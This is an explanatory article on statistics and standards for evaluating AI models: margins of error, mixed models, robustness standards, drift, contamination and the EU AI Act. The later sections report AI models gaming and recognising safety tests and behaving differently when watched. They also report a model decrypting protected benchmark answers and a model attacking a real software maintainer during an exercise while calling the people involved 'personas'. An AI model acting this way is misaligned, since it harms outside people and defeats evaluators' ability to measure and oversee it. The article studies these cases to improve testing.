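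For N questions with R runs each, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, give the variance of the score for each target:

benchmark accuracy: W / (N × R)

generalized accuracy: (B + W/R) / N

Suppose a benchmark has 198 questions, and a model always answers 150 correctly, never answers 24 correctly, and answers the other 24 correctly half the time. Its expected score is (150 + 12)/198, or 81.8%. Only the 24 questions it answers inconsistently contribute to W, which is 24 × 0.25/198 = 0.030. B is 0.118. With one run per question, the 95% margin is 2.4 points for benchmark accuracy and 5.4 points for generalized accuracy.

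The margins differ because one covers repeating the test with the same questions and the other covers writing new ones. In a repeat, the model would again answer the same 150 questions correctly, and only its results on the 24 uncertain ones could change. A new set of 198 questions might contain 15 impossible ones or 35.

The example is roughly realistic. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026) describes a test in which three models each answered 30 randomly drawn GPQA Diamond questions ten times. Only 8 of the 30 questions had a success rate between 10% and 90% for any model. The figure was 21 of 30 on a set of hard mathematics problems, so W can be much larger on other question sets.

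In *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, Ye (2026) considers benchmark accuracy the right target when the benchmark itself is of interest, for instance when two models take the same published test. Generalized accuracy is the target when the problems represent a population of tasks. In *New Report*, a summary of AI 800-3, NIST leaves the choice to the evaluator but wants it stated. Most leaderboard readers probably want generalized accuracy, since hardly anyone needs the answers to the benchmark's particular questions.

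### More runs or more questions?

Repeating the test helps with one target far more than the other:

| Runs per question | Margin for these 198 questions | Margin for similar questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 points | 5.4 points |
| 5 | 1.1 points | 4.9 points |
| Unlimited | 0 | 4.8 points |

An evaluator who wants to halve the 5.4 points needs about four times as many questions.

A common mistake is to treat 5 runs on 198 questions as 990 independent answers. This gives a margin of 2.4 points, which is about twice as wide as it should be for benchmark accuracy and half as wide as it should be for generalized accuracy. Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern when they ran 16 models five times on 99 recent LeetCode programming problems, with two prompts. The pooled interval was typically 1.96 times too wide for the fixed problems and 2.05 times too narrow for new ones. Unlimited repetition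 would have narrowed the interval for new problems by only 14% for the median model, though it would probably help more at temperatures higher than the 0.3 they used.

Repetition is still useful because, after a single run, the evaluator can't tell the 24 uncertain questions from the rest, and so can calculate the 5.4 points but not the 2.4. Two or three runs are enough to separate W from B. Zhou and colleagues calculate that repetition becomes worthwhile when a new, checked problem costs more than about 3.5 times as much as one more answer, as it nearly always does if an expert has to write it.

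Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to remove W, though this seems to take less computation than repeating the test. If the model then always solved 12 of the 24 uncertain questions and always failed the other 12, the margin for benchmark accuracy would fall to zero. But the margin for generalized accuracy would stay at 5.4 points however often the evaluator repeated the test, because the uncertainty would have moved from W to B.

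Some questions about a fixed benchmark remain open after many runs. Ye shows that the data give only a lower bound on the share of problems that a model can *ever* solve. A problem that the model failed 128 times in a row may still have a success rate of 2%, by the rule of three.

### When two models differ on one measure only

Suppose a second model never solves 20 of the 150 questions that the first always solves, but always solves 12 of the 24 that the first never solves. The two models have the same chance of solving each of the other questions. The second model's expected score is 77.8%, which is 4.0 points lower than the first's.

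For these 198 questions, the margin on the difference is 3.4 points, so the first model is better on this benchmark. When the result is generalized to similar questions, the margin is 6.5 points, and the second model might well be better. NIST notes that some pairs of models in its GPQA Diamond results may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A developer can therefore correctly claim that its model beats a rival's on GPQA without having shown that the model knows more science.

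The 6.5-point margin comes from comparing the models question by question, as Miller recommends. An evaluator who knew only the two total scores would need a margin of 7.9 points. Pairing the results this way narrows the margin because models tend to miss the same questions, and this shared difficulty cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other. Pairing requires no extra testing, but outsiders can do it only if developers publish their results for each question.

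### Mixed models, step by step

Psychologists ran into this problem long before language models existed. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) retells an example in which one experimenter picks some nouns and verbs, tests people on them, and finds a significantly higher result for nouns. A second experimenter picks other words and finds a significant difference in the opposite direction. Both accounted for variation between people but not between words. In 1973 the psychologist Herbert Clark called this the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. According to *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026), the field responded by shifting to mixed models, which estimate both kinds of variation.

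Keller and colleagues apply a version called a generalized linear mixed model (GLMM) to benchmarks. "Generalized" here means that the method can handle right-or-wrong results, and has nothing to do with generalized accuracy. A simple one works like this:

1. Express each chance of success p as log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). A chance of 50% becomes 0, 88% becomes 2 and 12% becomes −2. Unlike percentages, log-odds have no upper or lower limit, so it is safe to add and subtract them.
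2. Assume that the log-odds equal the model's ability minus the question's difficulty. A model with ability 2 has an 88% chance on a question of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance on one of difficulty 3.
3. Treat the abilities as fixed, because the evaluator wants to compare these particular models. Treat the difficulties as random draws from a bell curve centered on 0, because the questions stand for others like them. Having both kinds of term is what makes the model "mixed".
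4. Let software find the abilities and the width of the bell curve that best explain all the right and wrong answers together.
5. To estimate generalized accuracy, average the chance of success over new difficulties from that curve. If its standard deviation is 3, the model with ability 2 has a generalized accuracy of about 72%. This is lower than its 88% on an average question because hard questions reduce its chances more than easy ones can raise them.

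The width of the curve shows the variation between questions. The variation within a question follows from p and is largest when p is 50%.

Evaluators can add more terms. *HiBayES* (Luettgau et al., 2025) provides software for Bayesian models of this kind, and the UK AI Security Institute's *HiBayES* page recommends them for evaluations with several layers, such as those of agents. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) fits such a statistical model to 29,923 results from 54 AI models, 13 scaffolds and 9 benchmarks, with terms for how well an AI model suits a benchmark and how well a scaffold suits the AI model on that benchmark. Either effect can change a ranking even when average abilities stay the same, and adding tasks to one benchmark wouldn't show how the ranking changes on another.

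### What NIST found with 22 models

Keller and colleagues tested 22 leading models on the benchmarks GPQA Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge questions in several languages). The GLMM gave estimates of generalized accuracy similar to those from simple averages, but with narrower intervals. The usual standard error made the intervals for benchmark accuracy much too wide, as in the example of 198 questions.

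The extra precision comes from extra assumptions, including that the questions' difficulties follow a bell curve. If a benchmark contains ten questions with wrong answer keys, they will form a separate clump at the difficult end of the scale, which a bell curve doesn't fit. NIST says that evaluators can check some of the assumptions, and that the difficulty estimates can point to problematic questions. Evaluators can't check whether the difficulties of questions that nobody has written follow the same curve.

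Separating the two kinds of variation also reveals differences that an average hides. A group of models scored roughly 83% on each of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one about small tables of data and the other about whether an argument is logically valid. On the table task, results varied more from one question to another, but models were more consistent when they answered the same question repeatedly. A user could therefore learn which table questions to avoid, while asking several times would be more useful for the logical arguments.

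Human labels were a weak guide to difficulty. GPQA's question writers had labelled each question by level, from hard undergraduate to expert, but the median difficulty for the 22 models was almost the same at each level. Chemistry questions, however, were harder for the models than physics or biology questions. NIST suggests that different questions are difficult for people and for models, or that the labels are inaccurate even for people. Other research points to the first explanation. *RIDE* (2025) reports a correlation of only 0.34 between human ratings of mathematics problems and their difficulty for 35 models. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) also finds mostly weak correlations, with somewhat stronger ones for the number of reasoning steps and question length in some datasets.

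"Similar questions" are harder to define for models than for students. An exam board knows what students find hard, so it can write a new exam of about the same difficulty as an old one. Benchmark writers can match a new set of questions to an old one by topic and level, but the new set may still be much easier or harder for models.

### Questions that come in groups

The sampling assumption also requires independent draws. Reading-comprehension benchmarks break it by asking many questions about the same passage, and a model that misreads the passage may get all of them wrong. Survey statisticians measure the damage with the design effect:

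design effect = 1 + ρ × (n − 1)

Here n is the average number of questions per group and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group. If ρ is 0, each question counts separately, and if ρ is 1, each group counts as a single question. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, applies this formula to language models.

Miller calculated standard errors for Anthropic's models with and without this correction. DROP has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and the correction tripled its standard error, so the questions carried about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. MGSM asks each of its 250 mathematics questions in ten languages. The correction nearly doubled its standard error, so the 2,500 questions were equivalent to about 700 independent ones. On RACE-H, another reading test, the correction raised the standard error by only 10%.

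The usual formulas also need a reasonably large sample. In simulations from *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025), intervals that should have contained the true accuracy 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer. The correction for groups didn't solve this on small benchmarks. In the worst case, a model that answers 20 out of 20 questions correctly scores 100% with a margin of error of zero. The Wilson interval, a formula from 1927 that Bowyer and colleagues recommend for ungrouped questions, gives 84% to 100% instead.

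### Ranking many models

Comparing many models on a leaderboard makes a false finding more likely. Twenty-two models make 231 pairs. If all the models were equally good and an evaluator tested each pair at the 5% level, about 12 pairs would still appear to differ. Software such as evalstats, introduced in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), widens the intervals to allow for this and puts models that the data can't distinguish in the same band.

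Rankings often look much less detailed after such an analysis. On the 99 programming problems, Zhou and colleagues could not separate 12 of the 15 adjacent pairs in their ranking of 16 models, including the top three. For every model but one, the plausible ranks covered two to four places. They resampled problems but did not correct for the number of pairs, so even the three clear differences may be slightly overstated.

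### What TS 4213 prescribes

The ISO/IEC standard *Assessment of machine learning classification performance* (2022), or TS 4213, covers some of this for models that sort items into classes, such as spam and not spam. ISO/IEC has marked it for revision but not withdrawn it. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Assessment of Machine Learning Classification Performance* (2023) is an identical national edition.

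Several of its rules suit language models too. Evaluators must use the same test data for every model they compare, and account for the number and distribution of test samples in their claims. They should also report significance tests or say that they did none. The standard's procedure for multiple comparisons is labelled the Bonferroni correction but is actually Holm's more powerful version.

The most important rule for choosing questions is that test data "should be representative of the intended use of the system", but this is only a recommendation. An evaluator can follow it for a spam filter but not for a general-purpose model. A mandatory rule forbids overlap between test data and training data, but compliance is hard to verify for a language model because its training data may include much of the public web.

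TS 4213 doesn't distinguish benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. It defines a population as "a search space with all possible observations captured during a trial", which could mean either the items in the test or every item that could have been in it. An evaluator can follow the standard and still not know which of the two margins to report.

The standard warns against relying on accuracy alone when classes differ in size. In its worked example, a classifier sorts 4,964 samples into three classes and gets 86% right overall, but only 29% (65 of 223) in the smallest class.

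Most of the other metrics depend on a fixed list of classes, which free text doesn't have:

| Metric in TS 4213 | What it needs | Use for free-text tax advice |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | A right-or-wrong verdict on each item | Works once someone has graded the answers |
| Precision, recall, F1 | A class to detect | Works for a single yes-or-no feature, such as whether an answer warns about foreign tax |
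| Specificity | A count of true negatives | Works for the same kind of feature, but has no meaning for the answer as a whole |
| Area under the ROC curve | A score for each item and a threshold to vary | Works only if the model also states a probability |
| Exact match ratio | The complete set of correct labels | Works for a checklist, but not for wording |
| Throughput | A count of outputs per second | Misleading unless the answers have similar lengths |

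These metrics remain useful for the ordinary classifiers used alongside a language model, such as a program that decides which questions to forward to a human adviser or a model that grades answers as right or wrong. A grader that accepts 95% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones has a recall of 95% and a specificity of 90%, and TS 4213 applies to it almost without change.

### An undefined population of uses

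Evaluators could make most of these repairs with little effort and no new theory. They can say which accuracy they mean, count groups instead of questions, compare models question by question, and publish an interval of the right width. A leaderboard with these changes would probably have far fewer winners.

Defining the population is a different kind of task. Zhou and colleagues are unusually open about this. They can describe their population only approximately, as the free public LeetCode problems released in a window ending on 22 March 2026. They took the most recent problems rather than a random selection, so they call the wider interpretation of their results "an idealisation". Psychologists do something similar when they generalize from their own students to adults, and their results still have some value. But readers can at least ask how students differ from other adults, whereas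 it is much harder to say how 198 science questions differ from everything people will ask a model.

An employer that has deployed a tax adviser can avoid much of the difficulty by sampling from the adviser's logs. If accountants accept 348 of 400 answers drawn at random from last quarter's 12,000, the adviser's estimated accuracy for that quarter is 87%, with a margin of about 3.3 points. The interval has the same meaning here as in the bolts example.

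Before release, the developer of a general-purpose model has no such logs. If all 198 questions state every relevant fact, the developer also has no way to calculate how much the margin should widen to allow for this, so a margin of 10 points instead of 5.4 would be a guess. The 5.4 comes from how much the model's success varies among those questions, and that variation contains no information about how well the model performs when an employee forgets to mention Portugal.

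## Does a result still hold when inputs, models or test awareness change?

A margin of error covers only new questions that resemble the old ones, so it doesn't account for an employee who types "Portgual", a provider that replaces the model overnight, or a model that behaves differently because the prompt looks like an exam. Engineers call a system robust if it keeps performing when conditions change. SC 42, the ISO/IEC committee for AI, has a series of documents, numbered 24029, on assessing the robustness of neural networks. Part 1, a technical report (ISO/IEC, 2021), surveys statistical, formal and empirical methods, including field trials. Part 2, *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (ISO/IEC, 2023), covers mathematical proof.

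### Proving that a label stays the same

The main property in Part 2 is stability, the extent to which a network's output stays the same when its input changes. ISO/IEC wants evaluators to establish stability over a whole domain (a defined set of possible inputs), not just for the examples in a test set. If a network labels a photograph "car", for example, an evaluator might ask whether any change to the photograph within a certain limit would change the label.

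Consider a toy classifier that looks at three gray pixels, each with a brightness from 0 to 255. It answers "car" if the following sum is positive and "airplane" if it isn't:

s = 0.4 × x1 − 0.2 × x2 + 0.1 × x3 − 20

For brightnesses of 120, 80 and 100, s is 22, so the answer is "car". If each pixel can change by up to 8, s is lowest when x1 and x3 fall by 8 and x2 rises by 8. This lowers s by 8 × (0.4 + 0.2 + 0.1) = 5.6, to 16.4. The sum is still positive, so the label is "car" for all 17^3 = 4,913 images in the region, and the evaluator didn't have to test any of them. If each pixel can change by up to 40, the image with brightnesses 80, 120 and 60 is a counterexample, because its s is −6.

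A real network has many layers of such sums. Verification software can carry a range of possible values from layer to layer, but it usually has to widen the range a little at each step. If the final range runs from −3 to 40, an image that reaches −3 may or may not exist, so the result is inconclusive. Trying every image is infeasible, because a color photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 brightness values, and letting each change by up to 2 gives more than 10^105,000 images.

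A proof of this kind covers only one photograph, which is why ISO/IEC calls the property local. The limit on pixel changes is also only a substitute for "still looks like the same car". Rotating the photograph by 5 degrees changes many pixels by far more than 8, so rotation needs its own limit, in degrees. Stability also doesn't show that a classifier is accurate, since one that answered "car" to every image would be perfectly stable.

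### Why text has no agreed distance

The method works for images because a very small change in brightness almost never changes the right answer. In text, the size of a change and its importance have little to do with each other:

| Change to the employee's question | Characters affected | Should the advice change? |
|---|---|---|
| "183 days" becomes "184 days" | 1 | Possibly, because many tax treaties have a threshold there |
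| "Portugal" becomes "Portgual" | 2 | No |
| "I am resident" becomes "I am not resident" | 4 | Yes |
| The employee rewrites everything in formal English | Most of them | No |

Researchers can also measure distance in other ways, for example by having a second model convert each sentence into a list of numbers, with similar meanings close together. Any proof then depends on the second model separating 183 days from 184, which somebody has to show.

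ISO/IEC acknowledges that language differs from images. It says that there are at most 256^(3n) color images with n pixels, but infinitely many valid English sentences. Another of its examples says that sentence length is always bounded, which would make the number of sentences finite. Whether the number is finite makes little practical difference, because nobody could try every prompt either way.

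An evaluator can define a smaller region with a list of substitutions. If ten words in a question each have four acceptable versions, there are about a million variants, and a computer could run them all. But "income" and "salary" are interchangeable in some sentences and not in others, so a person has to check the list. Proof is also harder for transformers, the networks that language models use. ISO/IEC describes their self-attention layers, which combine information from every part of the input, as the most challenging to verify.

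### Measuring the drop instead

Part 3 of the series fits language models better because it relies on statistics. It is a draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025), and voting on it closed in April 2026. The evaluator chooses a kind of disturbance, such as typing errors, applies it to a sample of inputs and measures the effect, without having to define a general distance between texts.

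The draft has two main ways to measure the effect, and they can give conflicting results. Suppose the employer's tax adviser answers 87 of 100 questions correctly, and 86 after a program swaps neighbouring letters. That 1-point drop passes if the limit is 3 points. But the typing errors may have turned six right answers wrong and five wrong answers right. An evaluator who checks each pair of answers would then find that 11% of the verdicts changed, and the adviser would fail if the limit were 5%. The employer should probably care about both figures, because an employee who gets a different answer after a typing error has reason to distrust both answers.

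ISO/IEC requires the evaluator to set the threshold before the test but doesn't suggest any values. It also requires a documented domain of intended use. In its example, a speech recognition system for the German spoken in Germany has to cope with background noise but not with Austrian German, which is outside its domain. An adviser limited to payslips has a similarly restricted domain, and the question about Portugal is outside it. A general-purpose model has no such limit, so its developer can't excuse a failure by saying the input was outside the domain.

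A model's accuracy can change substantially when a prompt changes in ways that shouldn't affect the answer. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023), Sclar and colleagues changed only the format of prompts, such as spacing, capital letters and the punctuation between a question and its answer. The accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, a small model from Meta, differed by up to 76 percentage points between formats. In one test in *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2024), grade-school mathematics problems contained an extra clause that sounded relevant but didn't affect the answer, and accuracy fell by up to 65%.

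Both experiments used models that are now very old. The agents that Rabanser and colleagues tested in 2026 kept 76% to 96% of their normal accuracy when another model reworded their instructions. Although the tasks differ too much for a precise comparison, models still appear to be sensitive to wording, but less than they were.

The gap between the best and worst format grows with the number of formats an evaluator tries, so figures such as "up to 76 points" need some care. If a model is right 80% of the time whatever the format, and an evaluator tests each of ten formats on a different set of 100 questions, the best and worst scores will typically differ by about 12 points through chance alone.

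### Drift when few answers have grades

Even if wording made no difference, the mix of questions could change after the test. TS 42119-2 calls this concept drift if it lowers performance. ISO/IEC gives the example of a system designed for equal numbers of male and female speakers, which may perform differently if 80% of the speakers are men. The draft therefore requires organizations to collect representative data during operation and check it against the original thresholds, at regular intervals that depend on the risk.

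Detecting a change in inputs takes much less work than detecting that answers have become worse. A program can sort thousands of questions by subject, so an employer would quickly see that the share about foreign work had risen from 5% to 10%. But sorting by subject wouldn't reveal that a new tax rate had made the adviser's answers wrong. For an 80% chance of detecting that the adviser's error rate had doubled from 5% to 10%, accountants would have to grade about 435 answers from before the change and 435 from after it. An employer that pays for 100 grades a month would need more than four months to grade the answers from after the change.

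Open-ended use makes both tasks harder. Suppose one request in 10,000 is about a particular visa. A random sample of 1,000 graded answers has a 90% chance of including none about that visa. A provider with 10 million requests a day would receive 1,000 about it, and the model could get every one wrong without affecting the error rate measured in such a sample. The provider can grade extra answers about visas only if someone thinks to check that subject.

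Some signs of error don't require a grader, such as users complaining, asking the same question again or abandoning the conversation. But these mostly reveal errors that users can recognise, and an employee who receives confident but wrong advice about Portugal has no reason to complain.

### Unannounced updates and new tools

ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 calls periodically repeating the initial model tests "essential" for consistent performance. Repeating the same questions can reveal a change in the model but not in what people ask. An employer that also grades fresh answers from its logs can often tell which has changed. If the adviser still gets 87% on the old questions but only 80% on the new ones, people are probably asking harder questions. If both scores fall by the same amount, the employer should suspect a model update, or a new tax law that has made the old answer key wrong.

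A fixed test can also make a change look larger than it is. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou at first reported that GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers had fallen from 97.6% to 2.4% in three months. Every number in their test was prime. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that the later version had mostly switched from answering "prime" to answering "not prime". After Chen and colleagues added numbers that weren't prime, accuracy fell from 84% to 51%, which is still a large drop.

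What the employer should test again depends on what changed:

| Change | How the employer might notice | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| The provider replaces the model under the same name | Results on fixed questions change | Everything the old results covered |
| The provider stores the model's numbers at lower precision | It may not notice | The same questions as before, compared one by one |
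| The provider rewrites its own instructions to the model | The tone changes, or the model refuses more often | Rules and refusals, then a sample of everything else |
| The provider connects a search tool | Answers begin to cite web pages | Questions that need a search, with the tool working, failing and returning false information |
| The employer edits its own prompt | It has a record of the edit | The questions it meant to improve, and a sample of the others |

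The ISO/IEC draft of Part 3 is fairly demanding about changes that a developer makes on purpose. It recommends a statistical check whenever deployment changes a network's numerical precision, and a re-evaluation has to reproduce the original verification and validation. A customer who doesn't know about a change can't follow this advice.

How much testing the employer needs depends on the records it kept. Suppose an update changes 3% of the adviser's answers from right to wrong and 1% from wrong to right, so that accuracy falls from 90% to 88%. If the model's verdicts didn't vary from run to run, the employer would have an 80% chance of detecting the loss with about 780 questions, provided it had saved the old result for each one. If it had saved only the total score, it would need about 3,800 questions for each version, and the provider may already have withdrawn the old version. Some providers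 let customers stay on a dated version for a time, which at least lets them choose when to retest.

### Contaminated test questions

A fixed set of questions becomes less secret every time someone publishes or discusses it. Contamination means that a model's training data included test questions or close copies of them. ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 defines test data as disjoint from training data. By that definition, a benchmark that has leaked into a model's training data is no longer test data for that model.

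Outsiders usually can't check for leaks, because developers rarely publish the training data. Developers can search it themselves, but a search for identical text misses translations and paraphrases. Some benchmark writers add a canary string, a unique sequence of characters that developers can use to filter out documents containing the questions. The filter misses copies of the questions that omit the string.

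If a model would answer 70% of new questions correctly but has memorized the answers to 20% of the benchmark, its expected score is 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.70 = 76%. An evaluator who sees only the 76% can't calculate the 70% without knowing how many answers the model memorized.

Researchers can estimate how much memorization raises a model's benchmark score by writing new questions that closely resemble the old ones. Zhang and colleagues did this for the GSM8K mathematics benchmark in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). Some models' accuracy was as much as 8% lower on the new questions, while many leading models showed little sign of having memorized the originals. No single figure applies generally, because the effect depends on the model, the benchmark and how widely the benchmark's answers have spread.

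A lower score on new questions also does not prove contamination. Recht and colleagues made a new test set for ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, and they concluded that the new images were slightly harder. Machine learning researchers therefore had trouble interpreting reused test sets well before today's language models.

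Models that can search the web may also find answers during the test. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that answers to BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard-to-find facts, have appeared in papers, blog posts and code repositories. In some cases, Claude Opus 4.6 recognised which benchmark it was taking and decrypted the protected answers. Searching its training data for the questions would not have revealed this.

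### NIST's tests on withheld data

The most direct remedy is to keep the test questions secret. NIST (2026) launched the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) in July to do this. Organizations submit unpublished data with a task, developers submit models, and NIST runs the tests in a closed environment. It plans to publish a leaderboard with scores and their uncertainty.

The program is still very small. It began with three tests and results from one model, although NIST eventually wants hundreds of tasks. Those tests, listed in NIST's *FAQs*, concern quantum dots, genomics data and events in videos, so none resembles a question about tax. Participation is voluntary, so a developer that expects a poor result may decide not to submit its model.

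NIST warns that results on these tasks "should not be expected to be similar" on new data and tasks. It thinks some generalization might become possible with many more tasks. Keeping the questions secret prevents memorization from inflating a score, but it doesn't make the questions representative of other data or tasks.

Secrecy also makes faults in a benchmark harder to find. The physicists who found so many faults in physics benchmarks could read the questions and reference solutions, but when the data are secret, only the evaluator and the data provider can check them. Secret questions can also become less useful without leaking. A developer that submitted 50 versions of a model and kept the one with the highest score would have partly fitted it to the hidden test, so the evaluator has to limit attempts or replace questions.

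### Does the model behave the same during the test?

There was little reason for older standards to require that an item behave the same way whether or not it is being tested, because a pump can't recognise a test. Several research groups report that language models now recognise tests, or at least raise the possibility that they are in one. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, reports Anthropic's finding that its Mythos model "privately considered" that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from its main set of behaviour tests. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no such awareness to nearly the level of American ones within a few months. The models included Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and the finding came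 from Neo Research, according to *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026).

Models can also be wrong about whether they are being tested. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise with internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the exercise that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the most serious run, it attacked the maintainer of a real software project and referred to the people involved as "personas", as if they were part of the exercise.

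In October, AISI researchers Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) published *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They recreated the situation in a simulation and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting that the maintainer was a real outsider. The more they added, the more often the model said, when asked directly, that an attack would cause real harm. Yet it continued the attack in every sample they observed, even with all 16 pieces. An evaluator who had only asked the model what it thought of such an attack would have learned little about what it would do.

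Järviniemi and colleagues left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of this part of the study because it showed so much awareness of being in a simulation that they couldn't trust the results. A newer Anthropic model, Opus 5.5, behaved better than its predecessors, but they think this may be partly because it more often mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in an alignment test. AISI and Anthropic disagree on whether better training or test awareness explains the improvement in newer models, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

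### What awareness does to a score

If a model never failed when it recognised a test, the measured failure rate would be simple to correct. If the true failure rate were f and the model recognised the test in a share r of runs, the evaluator would measure f × (1 − r). A true rate of 1% would appear as 0.71% if r were 29%, and as 0.1% if r were 90%. More runs wouldn't help, since even 300,000 clean runs would mainly show how the model behaves when it recognises a test.

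Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that all six models they studied did worse in OpenAI's safety tests than in similar situations in real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's purpose substantially raised its success rate if the stated purpose was correct and substantially lowered it if the purpose was wrong. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong purpose, which suggests that their behaviour was suited to a different test.

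In a small experiment posted on the forum LessWrong, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task designed to tempt models to cheat, telling them that the task was part of a benchmark measuring "agent behaviour". Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it, while its predecessor's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The line hints at the purpose of the test as well as revealing that there is one, so the result may fit what Hsu and Arnesen found, even if it seems to contradict it. It comes from a few days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

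Evaluators therefore know that test awareness can change behaviour, but they can't assume how much or in which direction it will change a new model's behaviour. Most of this evidence is about safety and cheating. On tests of ability, the clearest case is BrowseComp, where recognising the test helped because the answers could be found. Recognising a tax exam, for example, doesn't by itself give a model the tax knowledge it needs to pass.

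### Cars, nurses and models

The best-known older parallel to test awareness is Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software detected laboratory tests from signals such as speed and steering-wheel position. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the discrepancy by measuring emissions from moving cars, and European regulators later made road tests compulsory.

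Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software to detect emissions tests, and an inspector with the source code could have found the instructions. But a language model can learn to respond to signs of a test without anyone intending it, and no line of its code detects the test.

People who know they are being watched may be a closer comparison. Researchers call the resulting change in behavior the Hawthorne effect. Srigley and colleagues (2014) measured it in a hospital with electronic counters on soap and sanitizer dispensers. Staff used the dispensers about three times as often when an auditor was in sight. They knew what the auditor was looking for, much like a model that has correctly guessed the purpose of a test. But the counters kept running after the auditor left, so the hospital could measure the difference.

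### Remedies for test awareness

One remedy is to make tests harder to recognise. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes test software whose transcripts none of the tested models could reliably distinguish from records of real use. Evaluators can check this by asking a model to tell the two kinds of transcript apart, though a model that answers incorrectly might still respond to clues that it is being tested.

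Realistic tests are risky if the model can affect anything outside them. Anthropic investigated four incidents in which an evaluation partner's exercises were accidentally connected to the internet. Anthropic says the model had been told it was in a simulation without internet access. Evaluators need to isolate the test environment, because they can't rely on the model to notice when it is dealing with the real world.

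Developers can also observe models outside tests, as the hospital did with its counters. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists fixed tests alongside monitoring during training and internal use, simulated deployment, and adversarial auditing. Hsu and Arnesen say OpenAI is starting to directly track the gap between tests and real use. Monitoring real use avoids the problem of an artificial test, but it comes too late to prevent the first failure, and outside evaluators usually can't see the records.

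Evaluators can still learn something from a test that the model recognised. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model said it was in a simulation, since some models say the same in real use. Good behaviour is weaker evidence, because the model might have behaved worse if it had not recognised the test.

Evaluators also need to recheck whether a test is realistic with each new model. None of the models in Souly's April study could reliably recognise AISI's test software, but by October AISI had to set aside its results for GPT-6 Astra in a different simulation.

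## Should the old criteria be extended, supplemented or replaced?

AISI could set aside its results for GPT-6 Astra because no law depended on them. Companies that sell AI systems in the European Union will soon have less freedom to set results aside, because the AI Act makes accuracy and robustness legal duties for some systems. Somebody therefore has to decide beforehand what evidence will be enough to show that a system meets them.

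### Article 15 and harmonised standards

Article 15 of the Act applies to high-risk AI systems, which fall into two groups. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as screening job applicants, and Annex I covers AI in products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices. A payslip adviser probably belongs to neither group. But if the employer used the same model to rank applicants, the ranking system would be high-risk.

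The European Commission's *Article 15* requires a high-risk system to reach "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout its lifecycle, but it doesn't set any levels. The Commission has to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, and providers have to declare their systems' accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use (artificialintelligenceact.eu). If a ranking system agrees with experienced recruiters on 87% of applicants, for example, the provider can declare this figure without knowing whether it is appropriate or whether agreement with recruiters is the right thing to measure.

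In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) analyse Article 15 together with the rules for general-purpose models, and try to connect the legal terms with machine learning research. For the most capable general-purpose models, Article 55 requires evaluations and cybersecurity but no level of accuracy. Accuracy under the Act, like validation under ISO 9000, therefore applies to a system with a known purpose.

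Harmonised standards are supposed to supply the detail that Article 15 lacks. According to the JRC, the European Commission's research centre, once the EU's Official Journal cites such a standard, systems developed to it have a legal presumption of conformity. Companies can comply in other ways, but then they have to demonstrate compliance themselves. The Commission's *General FAQ* lists accuracy and robustness separately among the areas in which it requested standards. Each harmonised standard will have an annex that matches its clauses to the Act's requirements.

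### The European drafts on accuracy and robustness

CEN and CENELEC, its counterpart for electrical technology, are drafting the standards in a joint committee. The work was due by August 2025, but that April they told Euronews (2025) that it would extend into 2026. In October they took what *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls an "exceptional and temporary measure" to speed it up. The commentator adamleonsmith says one reason for the delay is that the Commission asked for standards in areas "where there is no existing state of the art".

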